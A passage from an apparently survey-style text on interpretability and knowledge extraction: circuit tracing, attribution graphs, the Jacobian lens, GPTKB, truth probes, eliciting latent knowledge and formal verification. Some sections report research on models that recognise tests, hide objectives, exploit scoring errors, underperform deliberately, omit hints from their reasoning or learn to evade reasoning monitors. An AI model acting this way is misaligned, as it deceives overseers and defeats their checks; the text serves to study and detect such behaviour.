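A list of concepts does not explain how a network gets from a prompt to an answer, so researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. Tan and colleagues describe a common procedure that represents the network as a graph, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the routes by which one component affects another as edges. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and on an altered version of it, then replaces the signals on some of the edges with those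 from the altered prompt. If replacing the signals on most edges leaves the model's behaviour on the original prompt unchanged, the remaining edges form a circuit.

The best-known circuit is from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 of these heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the name that remains. On its own, the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John".

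Such interventions can mislead, as ablation can. A year after Wang and colleagues' study, Makelov and colleagues showed that changing a single direction can change the answer even if the model does not normally depend on that direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) describes this result and calls for researchers to state the assumptions behind every causal claim and test at least one of them. Tan and colleagues add that the effect of changing one route can depend on another, so testing routes one at a time may give the wrong circuit.

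### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and layers are coarse units, since each can be involved in many unrelated tasks. Ameisen and colleagues instead trace circuits between features. They use a transcoder, which receives a layer's input and predicts its output, so its features can replace the layer's units. A sparse autoencoder is less suitable because it reconstructs activations without modelling how the network computed them. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty that limits how many features are active.

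The transcoder replaces the parts of the model that process each token separately, while the attention heads stay as they are. An attribution graph for a prompt then takes five steps:

1. Run the prompt through the model and record which features are active.
2. Keep the attention weights fixed at their values for this prompt, and add an error term wherever the features fail to rebuild the model's activations.
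3. Calculate the direct effect of each feature *s* on each later feature *t* as a_s × w_st, where a_s is the activation of *s* and w_st is the strength of the connection. With the attention weights fixed, these effects simply add up.
4. Remove the nodes that contribute least. The usual settings remove about nine tenths of them and reduce the share of behaviour explained by about 20 percent.
5. Group related features by hand, then check the graph's predictions by changing those features in the original model.

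Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, their graph showed the route through Texas that Amodei describes. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker, while the features for naming a capital hardly changed. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, though the graph also contained a shortcut to the answer.

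Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" activated at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed which final word was likely, but the same intervention at other tokens had no effect. The model had apparently selected possible rhymes in advance. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

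Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Others might arrive at a different share, since there is no fixed standard for a satisfying insight.

Ameisen and colleagues provide more objective figures. Their largest replacement model for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 percent of cases. They excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 percent confidence, so the overall rate would probably be higher. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the test model and 21.7 percent for Haiku.

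The error terms in step 2 make the replacement match the original on the prompt being studied, so that match is no evidence that the two work the same way. To test whether they do, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graph may therefore be accurate for a feature's immediate effects but not for a long chain of them.

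Some graphs leave out the most important step. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which was active on the correct answer. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention, which the method treats as fixed. For a disguised request to write malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused. An auditor might well be most interested in unusual prompts like this.

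### Training a network to have simpler circuits

Researchers can also train a network so that its circuits are easier to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models while forcing most of their weights to be zero, which left each unit with only a few connections. They then removed every part that a given task did not need.

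One task was to close quoted text in Python code with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The circuit for this task has one unit that detects quotation marks and another that distinguishes the two kinds. An attention head then uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and the second to copy its kind to the end of the text. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

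This is one of the results behind Gao's optimism about complete reverse-engineering. Larger sparse models also offered a better balance between capability and simplicity. But Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and training sparse models takes far more computation than usual. A clear circuit in a sparse model also does not explain a model that people already use unless the two are linked. Gao and colleagues tried to make such links, with preliminary success.

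### Words that a model is ready to produce

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a method that needs neither labelled examples nor a trained dictionary. It is called the Jacobian lens, and it translates an activation vector into words. Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change to a token's vector *h* at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, both at that token and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J_ℓ and calculate

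lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vectors into scores for each token, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of the words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from the effects of one context.

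When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. Suppressing the representations the lens identifies left the model fluent but impaired its more complex reasoning. In some safety tests the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test, and removing these representations could lead to malicious behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

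These are among the most practical recent results for auditors. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model. But the method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, gives mostly unreadable results in the first third of the layers, and misses most of what the model represents. A word such as "trick" may also appear because the model is considering a trick by someone else, so its appearance is a reason for an auditor to investigate further.

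### Several explanations for one network

More than one circuit can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check all the possibilities. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could calculate this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether only the first is 1 and then whether only the second is 1.

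Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that performed the task perfectly. On average, they found about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's units as logical operations such as "and" and "or". They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that might implement each one. They found 159 matches between algorithm and network that passed every interchange intervention, including matches for both algorithms.

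The total exaggerates how much the explanations differ, since two circuits may differ only by a redundant connection. But the two algorithms involve different intermediate steps, and even a perfect score on the field's standard causal test could not distinguish them. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two units in each hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem.

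Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. They compare this to physics, where different formulations of mechanics make the same predictions. The view is reasonable for someone who needs only the predictions, but it is less helpful to an engineer deciding which part to repair or an auditor asking whether the network reached its answer for an acceptable reason.

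Stricter tests can rule out some explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network in which either of two parallel parts, A and B, is enough to produce the output. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the network's behaviour. Both circuits fail if they must also predict what happens when each part is disabled, because disabling either one alone does not change the output. The paper shows that adding these interventions to the test leaves a unique explanation in this case.

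Another reply is that tiny networks may not resemble large ones, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Three papers suggest that the problem persists in larger models but differ on how serious it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that varying the inputs yields different circuits for the same task in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concludes that these circuits are functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varies the analysis, using only choices that a researcher could defend, and obtains circuits that are not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests groups of neurons in three families of language models and finds that alternative groups are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

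These findings may be compatible, since the studies vary different things. For now, a company that submits a single circuit as evidence about its model should also report whether other reasonable choices would have produced a different circuit.

### Strong on causes, weak on completeness

Causal faithfulness is the main strength of these methods. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, then checking whether its answer changes to California's capital, is a much more demanding test than checking that the model names the right capital. Probes do not automatically pass such a test, and even a successful intervention may be consistent with several explanations, but most rule sets have never been tested this way.

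An intervention can show that a feature matters in a particular case, but no comparable test shows that a description is complete, meaning that nothing outside it matters. Reconstruction errors, fixed attention and concepts missing from the dictionary all leave open the possibility that something else matters. Soundness is also uncertain, because a label may describe a feature wrongly. Some researchers have proved guarantees about circuits, though only for limited cases.

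Fidelity depends on the task. A circuit may reproduce most of one narrow behaviour. The replacement model's 50 percent agreement would be very low for an extracted rule set. Scope is often clear but small. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and the GPT-2 circuit covers one kind of sentence. Applying either more widely requires new tests, like those Smith and colleagues ran with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

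Comprehensibility is also limited. A single word from the Jacobian lens is easy to read, but an attribution graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. The simple diagrams that researchers publish depend on their choices about which features to group and which to leave out. Researchers have separately tested whether chess players can learn something new from concepts extracted from AlphaZero.

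A change to a feature takes effect in the running model at once, which helps correctability. But it can also affect other behaviour, because the same feature may serve several purposes. Gurnee and colleagues tried a less direct approach. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the related representations.

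All these methods examine activations and do not depend on a model's account of itself, so they are more promising than interviews for investigating deception. However, the Jacobian lens finds what a model is disposed to put into words, so it could miss a harmful process that never takes verbal form.

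## Facts and beliefs from language models

People can ask a language model what it has learned, which they cannot do with an image classifier. Asking takes little effort and needs no access to weights or activations, and the answers come in plain language. However, the answers are outputs, so they may omit or contradict facts that the network represents.

### A knowledge base built by asking

Benchmarks test facts that somebody chose in advance, so they reveal nothing about topics nobody thought to include. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) makes a similar complaint about mechanistic interpretability, where researchers also have to know what to look for. The GPTKB project instead lets each answer supply the next questions. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built the first version from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in five steps:

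1. Choose any subject. They chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945.
2. Ask the model for facts about the subject as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT".
3. Ask the model which objects are named entities. MIT is one, but a date is not.
4. Treat each new entity as a subject and repeat.
5. Merge duplicates, such as the relations "isA" and "instanceOf".

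The process reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. Ten layers took 27 hours.

*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with GPT-4.1, and *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) examined the result. Both versions identified entities by name, so the city of Munich and the film *Munich* became one entry. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives every entity a number and a short description. When "Munich" appears as a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, a language model compares it with the existing entries and creates a new one for the film. Identifying entities by name gave the Eurozone 365 members. The new version, which took 70 days to run, gives it 30, still nine too many.

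| | GPTKB | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $3,500 | $14,000 | $6,992 |
| Sampled triples judged true | 31% | 75% | 92.8% |

The last row exaggerates the improvement because the judging method changed. A language model judged each version's triples against web pages, but for the first two versions it saw only five search snippets per triple. It rated 61 percent of the first version's triples "plausible". For version 2.0, the judge could run its own searches and saw a description of the subject. Without that description, the share judged true falls to 80 percent, according to *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026). People who checked 200 triples from version 2.0 rated 94.5 percent true.

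### Is the knowledge base true of the model?

All these percentages measure accuracy rather than fidelity. For example, version 1.5 wrongly names William McKinley, who became president in 1897, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but GPT-4.1 may give that same answer whenever it is asked.

Asking the model again is a better test of whether the knowledge base matches it. Marriage is symmetric, but version 1.5 of the knowledge base records only 16 percent of its spouse relations in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing counterparts. It gave the right name for 9, gave no answer for 13, and made up an answer for the other 78. Most of these gaps therefore seem to come from the model rather than from an incomplete search. A rule that marriage is symmetric could fill them, but it would make the knowledge base more consistent than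 the model it is supposed to describe.

Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, repeated whole searches on narrow topics. Ten searches about ancient Babylon with GPT-4.1-mini all finished, and each found about 1,700 entities, but any two shared only about a third of their combined entity names. Some names differed only in wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", and about 58 percent of entities had a very close match in meaning. Well-known entities recurred more often than obscure ones. Searches with prompts in Italian, German or French had not finished after 96 hours. A search with Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, had not finished by then either. It had produced 2.5 million triples and strayed as far as Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947. A single run is therefore best treated as a sample of the model's possible output.

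A model's summary of its own knowledge can be wrong too. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it knew of more men or more women, and it answered men. In version 1.5 of the knowledge base, however, entries marked female outnumber those marked male by 1.16 to 1. They attribute this to the developer's efforts to reduce gender bias, but the explanation is uncertain because only about 22 percent of the people in the knowledge base have a recorded gender. In version 2.0, men outnumber women by about two to one. It is unclear whether this is because the models differ or because the two procedures select different people.

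### Facts that a model does not state

A model can also fail to state a fact that its activations seem to contain. To test this, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by how well a model ranks possible answers. Let S be any method of scoring an answer to a question *q* using the model. For each question, one pairs every correct answer *a* with every plausible wrong answer *b* and calculates

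K_q(S) = share of pairs (a, b) for which S(q, a) > S(q, b)

A score of 1 means that every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. K(S) is the average over different wordings of the question. External scoring methods may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to words, while internal ones may also use its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if, for some internal method T,

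average K(T) > highest average K(S) for any external S + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences.

In one test, researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The name is confusing because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and its probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true gave the correct ranking for five pairs, and a linear probe on its activations gave it for all eight.

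Gekhman and colleagues ran this test on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was not among them. Averaged over three models, K was 40 percent higher for the probe than for the best external method. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

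The practical gain was smaller. The models' ordinary answers were right 21.2 percent of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 23.7 percent. Accuracy would have reached 32 percent if the samples had always included the correct answer.

These results are good evidence that the activations contain more information about the right answer than the tested outputs do. They don't quite meet the definition, because it requires the internal method to beat every external method and Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. The comparison also favours the probe, because they trained it on labelled answers but did not train the external methods.

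*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests instead that apparently hidden knowledge may be knowledge that a model recalls only in some contexts. A model can state a fact when the question resembles the text it learned from, but struggles when the question is reversed. Letting it reason first helps most with rare facts and reversed questions. The small models that Gekhman and colleagues studied answered at once, so they might state some of their hidden knowledge if they wrote more before answering.

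### Reports that match what people believe

Gekhman and colleagues studied models that fail to produce an answer. A more serious problem arises if training teaches a model to say something other than what it represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces this problem with a model that predicts what cameras will show. A planning algorithm uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed a pleasant scene whatever was really happening. The model may represent the tampering because it needs to predict the footage, but the footage gives no sign of it.

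In their main example, the cameras guard a diamond in a vault. People train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it for agreeing with their own judgement. At least two kinds of reporter would do well:

- a *direct translator*, which answers according to what the predictor represents;
- a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and says that.

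Both reporters answer correctly when the camera shows whether the diamond is still there. Their answers differ if a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training favors neither strategy if people leave such cases out of the training data. If people include them and are fooled by the picture, training rewards the human simulator for repeating their mistake.

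More training data of the same kind would not help. Preferring the simpler reporter might not help either, because a direct translator has to connect the predictor's concepts, which may be unlike ours, to the human concept of a diamond. A capable predictor may already contain a good model of people, so simulating a person could be easier than translating directly. In its summary of the report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues worked, calls this mapping between concepts the core difficulty.

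A model trained on human judgements may perform well on questions people can check and still be a human simulator. The argument does not show that training will produce this result. The argument matters most for systems that have information their overseers lack.

### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels are the problem, one could try to find a model's knowledge without them. Burns and colleagues proposed a method for this, contrast-consistent search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

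CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, one text x⁺ that answers "yes" and one text x⁻ that answers "no". The model processes both, and CCS records the activations. It subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that a probe can't simply detect the word "yes". It then trains a probe to give each text a probability *p* of being true. The loss for one pair is

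L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is low if the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could minimize the loss by answering 0.5 to everything. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, and a pair with 0.9 and 0.8 has a loss of 1.13. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. The loss would be equally low if the probe called every true statement false and every false one true, so someone has to decide which end of the direction means "true".

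On ten question-answering data sets, CCS was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also remained accurate when prompts led the models to answer wrongly.

But truth is not the only feature that satisfies the loss, as Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). Let h(q) be any feature of a question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains the word "banana". Define a probe by

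p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is exactly zero even though the probe does not measure truth.

The proof doesn't show whether training would find such a probe in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they randomly added "banana" or "shed" to the end of each text, the method often learned to detect the word instead of the answer. When they inserted a character called Alice's opinion of each film review, it often learned to report her opinion. The second result is more worrying because it resembles the human simulator. A probe that tracks any consistent person's opinions fits the loss as well as one that tracks the truth.

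*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reduces the first problem by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately, which removes distractions such as the word "banana". The paper does not claim to separate a model's knowledge from the beliefs of a person it is simulating.

### Models with planted falsehoods and secrets

It is hard to test whether a method recovers knowledge that a model conceals, because researchers usually don't know what the model knows. They can solve this by planting the knowledge themselves. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. They then trained probes on the truthful contexts and tested them on the untruthful ones. The best probe closed 89 percent of the gap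 in AUROC between being as misleading as the model's false answers and doing as well as in truthful contexts. It closed 75 percent when the test questions were harder than the training questions.

This probe used labels and contrast pairs. Its success on harder questions is encouraging, because people would want to train a probe on questions they can check and apply it to questions they can't. But Mallen and colleagues knew the answers to the hard questions too, and brief extra training may leave a model's original knowledge unusually easy to find.

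*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a forensic test that shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys. The method presents a question with several candidate answers and uses the model's activations to identify which one it recognises as correct. Recognition scores were between 0.85 and 0.93 for every kind of concealment tested, including models that deliberately underperform and models that answer properly only if given a password. When training had removed the knowledge, recognition dropped to the level of questions the model had never been able to answer. The test could therefore help to distinguish concealed knowledge from missing knowledge. However, the auditor needs a list of candidates that includes the correct answer.

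*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of model with planted secrets, including one that hints at a secret word but never says it and one that acts on knowledge of the user's gender while denying that it has any. A separate language model acts as the auditor and tries to guess the secret. The most effective technique overall was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. Examining the model's activations also helped, but generally less.

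Hidden objectives are harder to find. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The result doesn't show how much access to the weights helped, because the training data also contained clues. Later that year, an automated investigator at Anthropic found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

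These success rates are not comparable, since picking a known answer from a list is much easier than working out an unknown objective. All of them were measured on secrets that researchers had planted. A tendency that emerges during ordinary training could be spread more widely through the network, and researchers would not know when their search for it was complete.

### Reasoning that a model writes down

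Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is itself an output and may not show how the model reached its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. Their attribution graph instead showed one route that estimated the size of the sum and another that determined its last digit.

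Haiku generated this explanation after its answer. Reasoning written before an answer can affect it, but may still omit important influences. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent.

*Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests why a model's text is only loosely related to its computation. Reasoning helped models answer simple factual questions that need no intermediate steps, in two ways. Writing related facts made the right answer easier to retrieve, and producing more text, whatever its content, let the models do more computation. However, invented facts in the reasoning made an invented answer more likely.

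A model's written reasoning is useful evidence about its behavior, especially when it reveals an unexpected plan. But if the text doesn't mention a reason, that is only weak evidence that the reason had no influence. Training a model against a monitor that checks its reasoning can also teach it to omit incriminating steps.

### Telling belief from its correlates

A probe that separates true from false statements may be detecting something that only correlates with truth, such as a familiar phrase. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text helps guard against this. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) finds that when models write their own answers, a classifier using ten features of the visible text does at least as well as probes on the activations. Much of what those probes detect may therefore be present in the visible text. This is also a reason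 for caution about Gekhman and colleagues' results, since their external methods used only the model's probabilities. The concern may apply less to their results, because they ranked competing answers to the same question.

A trustworthy method should also not report knowledge that a model lacks. In the same study, models read a description of an ant moving around a grid and judged a proposed final position. The wrong positions were correct answers to other questions, so the position alone did not reveal whether it was right. On long paths, which the models could not follow without writing out the steps, the models' own judgement scored 0.54 and the probe scored 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. On short paths the scores were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the models had partly worked out the answer without expressing it. The drop in recognition that Dingeto found after knowledge was removed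 is similar evidence.

Tests of a probe reveal more when the truth differs from what a person mentioned in the prompt believes. A probe passes if it gives the right answer whoever is mentioned, and fails if it follows that person's opinion. The last check is whether the model uses the claim the probe detects. If the model treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, replacing its internal pattern for that claim with the one for Canberra should also change where it says the country's parliament meets.

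If a method passed all these checks, there would be strong reason to think it reads a model's beliefs, at least on questions like those tested. But nobody can construct cases in which truth and human opinion differ for questions that no person can answer, and these are the questions Christiano and colleagues were worried about.

### What asking and probing can provide

GPTKB is the most comprehensible result that any extraction method has produced from a large model. Anyone can look up an entity or search all 38.4 million triples with a single query, and version 2.0 shows how it merged or separated each entry. Its fidelity is largely unmeasured, since most checks compare it with the web rather than with the model. As a description of GPT-5.1, it is not sound, because another run would produce different triples, and it is not complete, because the search covers mainly facts about named things.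 A probe for truth is harder to interpret than a list of facts, and it covers only the claims that somebody thinks to test.

GPTKB and probes are both limited in scope. GPTKB's contents depend on the prompts and their language, and a probe that works on quiz questions may fail on questions about a model's own plans. GPTKB provides no evidence of causal faithfulness, and probes provide it only when researchers also intervene on the activations. Correctability is also limited, because deleting a false triple from GPTKB doesn't change the model's answers.

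The methods differ most in whether they depend on the model's cooperation. A knowledge base or a written chain of reasoning contains only what the model outputs, while a probe can contradict the model's false answers, as the tests with "Bob" show. However, a probe trained on human labels may learn what people believe, and one trained without labels may learn something else entirely. An auditor can be more confident when a probe agrees with the model's written output, though a human simulator would also produce this agreement.

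## Proofs about what was extracted

Agreement between a probe and a model's written answers covers only the questions asked. Most fidelity figures are similarly limited because they come from samples. A proof gives a bound that holds for every input in a set the theorem specifies. It can establish soundness, which sampling cannot.

### A bound for every input

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes the usual form of such a theorem. A precondition picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition states what must be true of the network's output for each of them. A program called a verifier then looks for a proof, and it may find one, find a counterexample, or stop without a verdict. A verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true, and complete if it always reaches a correct verdict. Soundness and completeness here are properties of the verifier, not of an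 extracted description.

Many verifiers calculate bounds layer by layer. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. It has two hidden units, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 − x2), and outputs their total. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each unit lies between 0 and 2, and the output lies between 0 and 4. This calculation takes only a few additions, and the result holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

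The bound is loose because the two units can't both reach 2 at the same time. The first would need x2 = 1 and the second x2 = −1, so the true maximum is 2. A verifier that used only this method could not prove that the output stays below 3. It could split the inputs into smaller regions and treat each one separately, but that takes more computation. Because of the computation required, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification mainly where safety or security is critical.

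### Code that comes with a proof

A verifier is a large program that may contain bugs, so users need a reason to trust its results. In the 1990s, the programming-language researcher George Necula addressed a similar problem by introducing proof-carrying code. The producer supplies a program together with a proof that it obeys a safety policy, for example that it never touches another program's memory. Before running the program, the receiving computer checks the proof with a small proof checker, and rejects the program if the check fails. The computer's owner has to trust the checker and the policy, but not the producer or the way the producer found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to supply both the programs and the proofs.

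The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Suppose a verifier has reduced a question about a network to whether any x and y satisfy x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 0.6 and y ≥ 0.6. Adding the last two gives x + y ≥ 1.2, which contradicts the first. With thousands of inequalities, finding a combination that gives a contradiction may take a long search, but checking it only requires adding the inequalities in the given proportions. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such a combination exists whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution.

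Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, explains how researchers applied this lemma to Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. Isac and colleagues made Marabou produce proofs and wrote a checker for them in C++, but nobody had proved the checker correct. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote a checker and proved it correct in Imandra, a theorem prover that can calculate without rounding. Komendantskaya describes their checker as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

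### Discover, specify, write, prove

Max Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI* uses what he calls a toy example to describe how to get from a network to proved code. A network learns to add, and an automated tool examines it and produces Python code. A proof in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, then shows that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. The four steps are to discover the algorithm, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification.

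Discovery is the main bottleneck, since MIPS and similar tools have recovered complete programs only from small networks. Addition is easy to specify. For harder requests, an AI system can draft a specification, but people still have to judge whether it expresses what they want. Writing the code is probably the easiest step, now that language models routinely write software.

Automated proof has advanced quickly. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. By late 2026 AI systems were also producing machine-checked proofs in research mathematics. On a large 2025 software benchmark that Tegmark helped create, existing language models produced code with a valid proof for 82 percent of the specifications in Dafny, but only 27 percent of those in Lean.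 But even an excellent prover may be unable to find a short proof about a network whose workings are disordered.

### How understanding shortens a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing how a network works makes it easier to prove things about it. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

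Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on this accuracy for each network. Their proofs have two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. The second is the record of that calculation for one network. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

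They first studied one network with the usual methods of mechanistic interpretability. Its attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Across the 151 networks, a number gets on average about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number. In the sequence 10, 39, 40, 12, the 40 therefore gets about 77 percent of the attention and the 39 gets nearly all the rest.

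The longest proof uses none of this and simply runs the network on every sequence. The next longest, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, relies on the network's structure. Since attention produces a weighted average, the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. To cover 10, 30, 50, 20, the proof checks only sequences made from the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others, such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and treat many of the smaller numbers together. The team devised 102 proof strategies, 100 of them shorter than the cubic one.

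| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Quadratic, with simplified matrices | 2 million | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is a very good trade-off, since it takes about four million times less computation and loses less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs lose much more because they give the unexplained parts of the network the values that would hurt performance most, rather than setting them to zero. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation.

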